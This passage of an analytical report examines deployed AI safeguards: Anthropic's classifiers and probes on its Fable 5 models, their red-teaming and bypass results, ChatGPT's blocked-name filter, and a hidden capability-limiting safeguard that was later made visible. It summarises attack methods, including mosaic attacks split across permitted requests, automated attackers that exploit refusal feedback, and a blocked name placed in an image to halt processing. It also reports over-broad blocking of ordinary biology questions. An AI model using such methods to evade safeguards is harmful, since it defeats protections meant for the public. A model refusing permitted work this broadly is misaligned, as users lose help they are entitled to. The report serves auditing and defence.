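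The third and fourth systems are the fairest pair to compare because both faced the revised programme. At the third system's rate, the 198,000 queries to the fourth would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities, and they produced one. The probe cut the computation the safeguard needed to about an eighth, without a detectable loss of robustness. The data are too sparse to show that the probe made the safeguard stronger, or to rule out that it made the safeguard up to three times easier to break.

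The time attackers needed does not clearly distinguish the systems either. The only serious vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find, and the average in the third system was 33 hours. Four strategies got answers to all eight questions from the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. One strategy did so against the exchange classifier after 100 hours.

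No participant found a strategy that answered all eight questions on either of the last two systems, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found some for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty can therefore miss weaknesses that a well-equipped attacker would find. Cunningham's team also found that ordinary software faults around the classifiers could let attacks through, so an operator has to test the whole installed system as well as the classifier.

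### What the 0.05% refusal rate counts

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment. Anthropic ran the new system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and recorded its decisions without acting on them, so users never saw the refusals. In live use, some users would rephrase a refused question and others would give up, so the rate could rise or fall.

Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and says it is 87% lower than the original system's. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any that should have been refused. The two rates probably differ little, because harmful requests are rare and most flags are likely to be false alarms.

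The 87% reduction depends more on the choice of baseline, because it compares the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025. Cunningham's team measured only 0.073% for their own version of the 2025 design. The newest system refuses about a third fewer queries than that version, but about 40% more than the third system, which has no probe.

Those comparisons are rough as well, because the systems protected different models at different times, and users may bring different questions to each model. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but the main text describes a month of shadow deployment for the newest system. An operator can reasonably conclude that all four systems refuse fewer than one query in a thousand, but not that the newest is the least intrusive.

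### Claude Fable 5 and the fallback model

In June 2026, Anthropic applied the same two-stage design to computer security. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to everyone but had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. Another safeguard, which Anthropic at first hid from users, covered the development of advanced AI.

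A flagged request usually leads to a fallback instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the chat applications pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal that states the category of reason, unless they set up a fallback. The clinic's nurse would get an answer from Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own application, but might get no answer from the clinic's assistant if its developers hadn't set up a fallback.

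The notice and the category make these decisions easier to audit than a bare refusal would. Anthropic can also review the decisions itself, but this reduces customers' privacy. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduces a requirement to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers. This helps Anthropic find false positives and attacks spread over many requests. However, if a clinic used Fable 5, its patients' details would stay with Anthropic for a month, though Anthropic logs every time its staff look at the data.

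Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifier mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the most useful for large-scale abuse.

One test used ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. The model's work was unblocked until then. According to Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the safeguards blocked flagged responses, which suggests that the early turns were mostly preparation.

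The three unflagged episodes give a miss rate of 0.7%. Nobody in this test was trying to evade the safeguards, so this rate only measures how reliably they recognise undisguised attacks.

### Attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be unbreakable. Its stated aim was for them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Several outside groups tested them before the launch, as did an automated attacker that Anthropic built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training. The system card gives these results:

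| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two of the simpler tasks completed |
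| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one earlier attack | One browser attack and several simpler tasks completed |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known techniques | No harmful single request answered |
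| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

None of them found a universal bypass, a single method that unlocks most or all harmful cyber tasks. The automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards, so the new safeguards made a large difference on the same test.

The unnamed partner got no answers to harmful single requests, while the UK institute's team got some within a few hours. The partner used already public techniques, which Anthropic could have prepared for, whereas the institute developed a new one. A score of zero against known attacks is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, cited the partner's result as evidence of the model's robustness.

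The bounty results are not directly comparable with the automated attacker's 5%, because two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate per attempt, while 5% is a rate per task after up to 400 turns. Bounty participants also could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block or connect their own software directly to the model. The automated attacker could rewind, and real attackers may be able to do both. Anthropic acknowledges these limits, and also that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were not identical, because a probe has to be trained on the activations of the model it protects.

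The UK institute warned that its results were provisional and did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models. Another outside tester, ALICE, completed none of its tasks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

### A bypass three days after the launch

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

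Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. According to the company, the bypass reached only a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but the classifiers block as a precaution. A count of successful bypasses would treat this case like one that revealed something new. Anthropic therefore proposed rating each bypass on what it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

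Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure does not measure how well the classifier handles variations of the technique. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### A launch that blocked most biology questions

Anthropic chose broad coverage over accuracy at launch so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News points out, this figure includes justified fallbacks, so it is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful ones.

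The 5% figure is a hundred times the January system's 0.05%, but it is measured per session rather than per request. A session can contain many requests, and one flagged request is enough to flag the whole session. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per request. That would still be about five times the January rate, though this system covers far more subjects.

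An average over all users also doesn't show which users the fallbacks affected most. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Nearly every question useful to the clinic, including the nurse's, would have gone to Opus 4.8.

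To narrow the safeguard, Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the biology classifier, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. The questions that no longer trigger a fallback are either false alarms that the new classifier avoids or harmful requests that it misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no bypass rate that would show how many questions belong to each group.

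Users should now get Fable 5's own answers about symptoms, laboratory results and much clinical work. Questions about toxicology, virology and the design of molecules still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. The nurse's question is both clinical and toxicological, so either model could answer it, depending on how she phrases it.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026 with the same two-stage design for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, the safety margin is wider because the model is better at cyberattacks, but the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. The biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

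Part of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be limited to. A request that the old policy correctly blocked can therefore pass under the new one even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic also reports far fewer blocks on purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, which is better evidence that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

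The classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, so that test can no longer show whether a later version is better. For its separate test on finding flaws, Anthropic sampled real traffic flagged by its monitoring probes and used a language model to label it. That sample probably contains few of the requests that probes miss, so the test may make a system that relies on a probe look better than it is.

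Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, however, testers tried a mosaic attack, dividing a task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits. Four of these sessions ended with a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the crucial steps.

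Whether those four sessions count as bypasses depends on the definition. The classifiers had no forbidden exchange to block, yet Fable 5.1 contributed to an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1's contribution made little difference. Testing weaker models on the same four tasks would be the natural way to check this, but the card does not report such a test.

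Gray Swan, the company that ran the earlier bounties, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve either attack or defence. It obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. No successes in 100 attempts is still consistent with a true bypass rate of up to about 3%. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. In Anthropic's own test with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed several of the tasks, so it retested Fable 5 instead of relying on the original 5% figure.

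Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card, which has its own sections on biological threats and cybersecurity, in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A new model needs a new probe, so an operator choosing a model now should not assume that the block rates and test results for 5.1 still apply.

### Google's probes and OpenAI's topic filter

Google also uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed those probes. Their study covers only the user's prompt and leaves checks on the model's answers to future work. Anthropic's probe also scores the answer as the model writes it, so it can catch a request whose purpose becomes clear only in the answer.

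Google's researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They recommend combining probes with other measures, including ones that examine a user's overall behaviour. Their error rates come from prepared test sets, some of which include real user traffic with personal details removed, so they do not measure how many live requests the deployed probes flag. The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best in the study, but this does not show that Google uses it in its products.

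OpenAI described a two-tier system in its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain that a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and the system runs a check that needs more compute only if it does. Anthropic's January system instead looks for signs of an attack from the start. In the Fable 5.1 card, however, Anthropic says its probe escalates traffic that is "cyber related", which is closer to OpenAI's approach.

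A topic filter makes a simpler decision, and an attacker has to hide the subject itself, rather than just sound innocent, to get past it. The filter saves the most computation when few users ask about the subject. The second tier would examine a small share of the traffic on a general chat service, but nearly all of it at the clinic, where most questions concern biology or medicine.

To compare Google's or OpenAI's safeguards with Anthropic's, an operator would need to know the share of live traffic that the first stage escalates (5.5% for Anthropic), the share that the system finally blocks (0.05%), and the results of red-teaming under a shared definition of success. The study of Gemini's probes reports test-set error rates instead of the first two, and Cunningham's team describes only the structure of OpenAI's system.

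## Two public cases: blocked names in ChatGPT and hidden steering in Claude Fable 5

Most public information about these production systems comes from the companies that run them. In two cases, outsiders looked into a safeguard because its operator had not explained it or had hidden its effects. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT blocked certain people's names, which OpenAI had never announced. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would give weaker help with some AI research without telling the user.

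### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

On 26 November 2024, people on Reddit began asking why ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT broke off with a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. According to Entrepreneur, users could then only regenerate the answer, which produced the same error.

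Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a string filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. In outside tests, the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which developers use to connect their own software to its models, so the block was probably in the ChatGPT product and not in the models. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also appeared when a prompt contained the name only in reverse and asked ChatGPT to read it backwards. A filter that searched only the prompt would have found no match, so this one almost certainly checked the answer.

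Hood's case has the clearest history. Fortune (2023) reported that the Australian mayor learned ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, and nobody had charged him with a crime. Hood threatened to sue for defamation. Ars Technica reported that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. The site's reporters noticed that his name stopped ChatGPT in mid-2023, more than a year before "David Mayer" became widely known.

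OpenAI confirmed very little. It told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", and it removed that block in early December. A spokesman declined to discuss individual cases with the *New York Times*, whose story Deccan Herald also ran as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name*. He said only that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

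### Guesses about the reasons

Several proposed explanations involve the "right to be forgotten", which under European privacy law lets people have certain personal data erased. The table separates the public record on each name from the guesses.

| Name | Public record | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | A false bribery claim, a threat to sue, and OpenAI's agreement to filter the false statements | His was the first name on the list |
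| David Mayer | OpenAI says a tool flagged the name by mistake | The tool was protecting an heir of the Rothschild family, or reacting to a militant who had used the name as an alias |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, and he wrote about it in 2023 | OpenAI blocked his name to prevent a repeat |
| Jonathan Zittrain, US law professor | He says he never asked for a block | His writing about AI, or about the right to be forgotten, had something to do with it |
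| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | He wrote publicly about using European law to have ChatGPT delete his data | OpenAI dealt with a deletion request by blocking his name |
| David Faber, US television presenter | No known complaint | He made a request under European law |

Reporters disagreed about how much of this they had established. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accuses Ars Technica of presenting speculation as fact. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from Hood's case and was meant to stop ChatGPT from inventing claims about people. He added that OpenAI knew about his reporting and had not disputed it.

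The tests are good evidence that a filter existed. It is reasonable to infer that it blocked Hood's and Turley's names because ChatGPT had invented accusations about them, but Zittrain had made no such complaint. OpenAI did not dispute this explanation, but that adds little evidence because the company was declining to comment on individual cases.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* took OpenAI's statement as indirect confirmation that the other people whose names were blocked had made privacy requests. The commenter called this an example of the "redactor's dilemma", in which an attempt to keep something secret reveals it. Because OpenAI described one block as a mistake, people could infer that the others were intentional. To avoid this, OpenAI would have had to refuse to comment on every name, including the one it blocked by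 mistake.

### What testing could establish

The filter was easy to test because it gave the same result each time. The *New York Times* cites both law professors' work in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, so 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there. None caused an error. Ars Technica tried Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and ChatGPT wrote his name normally. So OpenAI was not blocking everyone cited in the lawsuit or everyone who had sued it for defamation, but these tests could not show how it chose which names to block.

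A tester can also check only the names someone thinks to try, so the six known names may have been the whole list or a small part of it. In his 2025 column *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, Rall wrote that ChatGPT had cut him out as well. Testing cannot establish who added a name, who asked for it, whether anyone reviewed the decision or how many users it affected.

ChatGPT itself did not explain the block. After OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", the *New York Times* asked ChatGPT why it had previously been unable to write the name, and it answered that it could normally mention any name. A language model has no information about a filter applied to its text after generation unless someone provides that information.

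The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) against relying on a model's explanation of its own behaviour. Such an explanation can offer clues about the model's training but does not establish the cause of the behaviour, and a plausible one can mislead users further.

### The cost to namesakes and documents

Blocking a name also affected other people who shared it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list if it included a student called David Mayer. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, one user entered "David Mayer" as their own name in ChatGPT, which then refused to acknowledge it.

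The block also let outsiders interrupt someone else's work. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that a barely legible blocked name in an image could stop ChatGPT and leave the user with no idea why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages.

If the clinic's assistant had the same filter, it might fail while summarising a referral letter from a doctor called David Faber. The staff member would see an error that looked like a technical fault and might retry several times. Counting such cases would give the filter's false positive rate, but only OpenAI could do that for ChatGPT.

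Blocking can also harm the people whose names are on the list. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) argues that executives have little reason to correct such blocks while they face no liability, and asks whether people should have a "right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

The filter also did not remove any false information from the model. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) classifies input and output filters as surface-level measures that leave the information inside the model and can be bypassed deliberately or by accident. The block did not cover the API, so an application built on the API could still have repeated a false claim about Hood if the model produced one.

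### The blocks after 2024

After OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", the other five names still stopped ChatGPT's replies. On 25 April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, reported that it still could not get an answer about Turley. The group also asked repeatedly whether ChatGPT was allowed to discuss him and got the same error, possibly because an answer would have included his name.

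The group suspected political bias because ChatGPT readily described Nina Jankowicz, a former government adviser on disinformation whose views on free speech oppose Turley's. Comparing two people cannot establish bias, and the difference in their views does not explain why the other names were blocked. The false accusation against Turley is a more likely reason for the block on his name.

This appears to be the latest dated public test of any of the original names, so it is unclear whether the five blocks remain. OpenAI now has a formal procedure for requests, described in its 2026 help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. People covered by certain privacy laws can ask the company to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. This helps the person named, but a user who receives an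 incomplete answer would need a separate notice to learn that OpenAI had removed something.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic described its safeguard publicly but hid each use of it. According to the original system card of 9 June 2026, the safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness without notifying the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the card's wording.

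The card listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors change its activations. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which an operator can switch on for selected requests. Anthropic introduced all three with "such as" and did not state which method applied to which request, so it is unclear how much of the safeguard relied on steering.

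The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about how well steering prevents disclosure. Anthropic wanted to reduce a broad capability, so an answer somewhat less useful to a rival laboratory could count as a success. The clinic, however, needs to keep a particular diagnosis out of an answer completely.

In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and behaviour it classed as apparent distress. The launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard. Anthropic does not say in that passage whether the reasoning failures had stopped.

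Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would affect 30% of their traffic. AI laboratories probably use Claude much more than that, which would lower the share, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

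The launch announcement listed the subjects covered by the other classifiers and promised that users would be told of every fallback, but it did not mention this hidden safeguard. People learned about it from a paragraph in a 319-page document.

### The case for hiding it

Anthropic gave two reasons for limiting this work. First, it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable precautions. Second, its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect the customers most willing to break them.

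Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the complaints, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

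The argument is plausible. An attacker who receives a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through, so the operator of a visible classifier may also block borderline requests as a safety margin. The essay points out that many automated attacks depend on feedback such as refusals, including one that the UK's AI Security Institute used against Anthropic's classifiers. A slightly worse answer is a much less reliable signal than a refusal. Attackers in the SaTML competition also benefited when a defence responded differently to the correct secret.

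If hidden safeguards are harder to break, though, it is unclear why Anthropic did not use them against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent. The essay raises this question but does not answer it. Its readers disagreed about how long the secrecy would last. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within a few hours, while another doubted that people could easily recognise weakened answers if they had never received the model's full-strength ones.

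### The objections

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Some of the criticism concerned power. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent support to the claim that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. These objections would also apply to a visible restriction, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

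Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, finds the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but accepts them as within Anthropic's rights. He describes the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

The essay explains that users who cannot detect a safeguard cannot report its false positives, although such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. The company could also extend the safeguard to more subjects without outsiders clearly noticing. Researchers working close to the restricted area could not tell whether their work would be affected, so some hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% does not include people who avoided the model for this reason.

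A user could not easily have detected the safeguard's effect by testing. Suppose Fable 5 normally completed 80% of a researcher's tasks and the safeguard reduced this to 60%. The researcher would need about 80 runs with the safeguard and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate fell only to 75%, the researcher would need about 1,100 of each. Users could not turn the safeguard off, so they could not make this comparison directly. A single prompt, by contrast, was usually enough to reveal a problem with ChatGPT's blocked names.

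### Visible fallbacks and refusal reasons

On 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, which is consistent with Anthropic's original argument for hiding the safeguard.

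One reader of the essay soon had a request passed to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would have missed the change without the notice. This is only one report, but it illustrates why users cannot rely on an answer's quality to tell whether a safeguard has acted.

Flagged requests about AI development now produced the same notices in Anthropic's applications, and the same refusal reasons for developers, as the other safeguards did. As of June 2026, each refusal reason came with a category label in a fixed format that software could read. Developers could have their own software try another model or ask Anthropic's servers to do so. If the servers switched models, the response recorded it. Some other Claude interfaces switched models automatically, and users could not turn this off, but the session's record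 included an event for each switch.

Structured categories could let the clinic's software count refusals by subject and show the developers, for instance, that most concerned biology. A category does not show which words caused the refusal or how close the score was to the threshold. The clinic also decides what to tell patients, so if its developers choose the automatic fallback and do not display the record of it, a patient may receive an answer from Opus without knowing.

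The revised card's changelog documents the reversal, but the card no longer lists the three original methods. It keeps only a brief reference to changing the model's capabilities while the model is running. An auditor who wants the original description needs an old copy of the card or a quotation from it.

### What each method leaves to check

A blocked name, a classifier's refusal and a weakened answer each leave different evidence. The table assumes the operator keeps proper logs and gives the outside auditor access to the listed material.

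| Method | What the user receives | What the operator can record | What an outside auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | A stopped or edited answer | The matching entry and its position in the text | The list, the matching rules and the text |
| Text classifier's verdict | A refusal or fallback, with a reason if the operator gives one | The text, score, threshold, policy and version | The classifier, and samples of blocked and permitted exchanges |
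| Probe score | The same as with a text classifier | The text, score, threshold, and versions of the model and probe | The same samples, the probe and the guarded model's weights |
| Altered activations | An answer that may look normal | When the change was applied, at which layer and how strongly | The weights, the change itself, and several answers with and without it |

String filters are the easiest to audit, but an auditor still needs the operator's records to learn why an entry is on the list. Altered activations are the hardest to audit because a log can record that a change was made without showing how it affected the answer.

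### Secrecy that the operator chose

OpenAI explained almost nothing about the blocked names, although a string filter is the easiest method to explain. Its staff could have found the matching name at once, and could have learned most of the rest from a record of who added it and when. There may be a good reason not to publish the list of blocked names, since it would draw attention to people who had asked for privacy. But instead of showing an error message that looked like a malfunction, OpenAI could have told users that a privacy filter had stopped the answer, without saying who had asked for the block or why.

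There may be nobody who knows exactly why a classifier or probe gave a request a high score, which limits what even a willing operator can explain. But the operator does know that the check exists, what the policy is and where the threshold is set, and it can decide whether to disclose each of these. It may have a security reason to withhold the exact score, because an attacker could use it to measure progress between attempts.

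Steering inherently hides some information, because an altered answer does not show what the model would otherwise have written. Anthropic separately chose not to tell users that their answers had been altered. Its safeguard acted only on selected requests, so the system had to identify them and could have attached a notice to each.

Anthropic made the safeguard easier to check by adding a notice and replacing the hidden changes with a fallback to a different model. A notice alone would have left users guessing which parts of a steered answer were weaker. The fallback gives users more information because they are told the name of the other model and can also test it directly.

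An operator with a strong reason to hide individual decisions from users could still show them to an independent auditor. The auditor could rerun a sample of altered requests with the safeguard off, then publish the false positive rate and the range of subjects affected. Attackers would get no feedback on their own prompts, and the operator would find it harder to widen the safeguard unnoticed. But a researcher would still not know whether the safeguard had weakened a particular answer.
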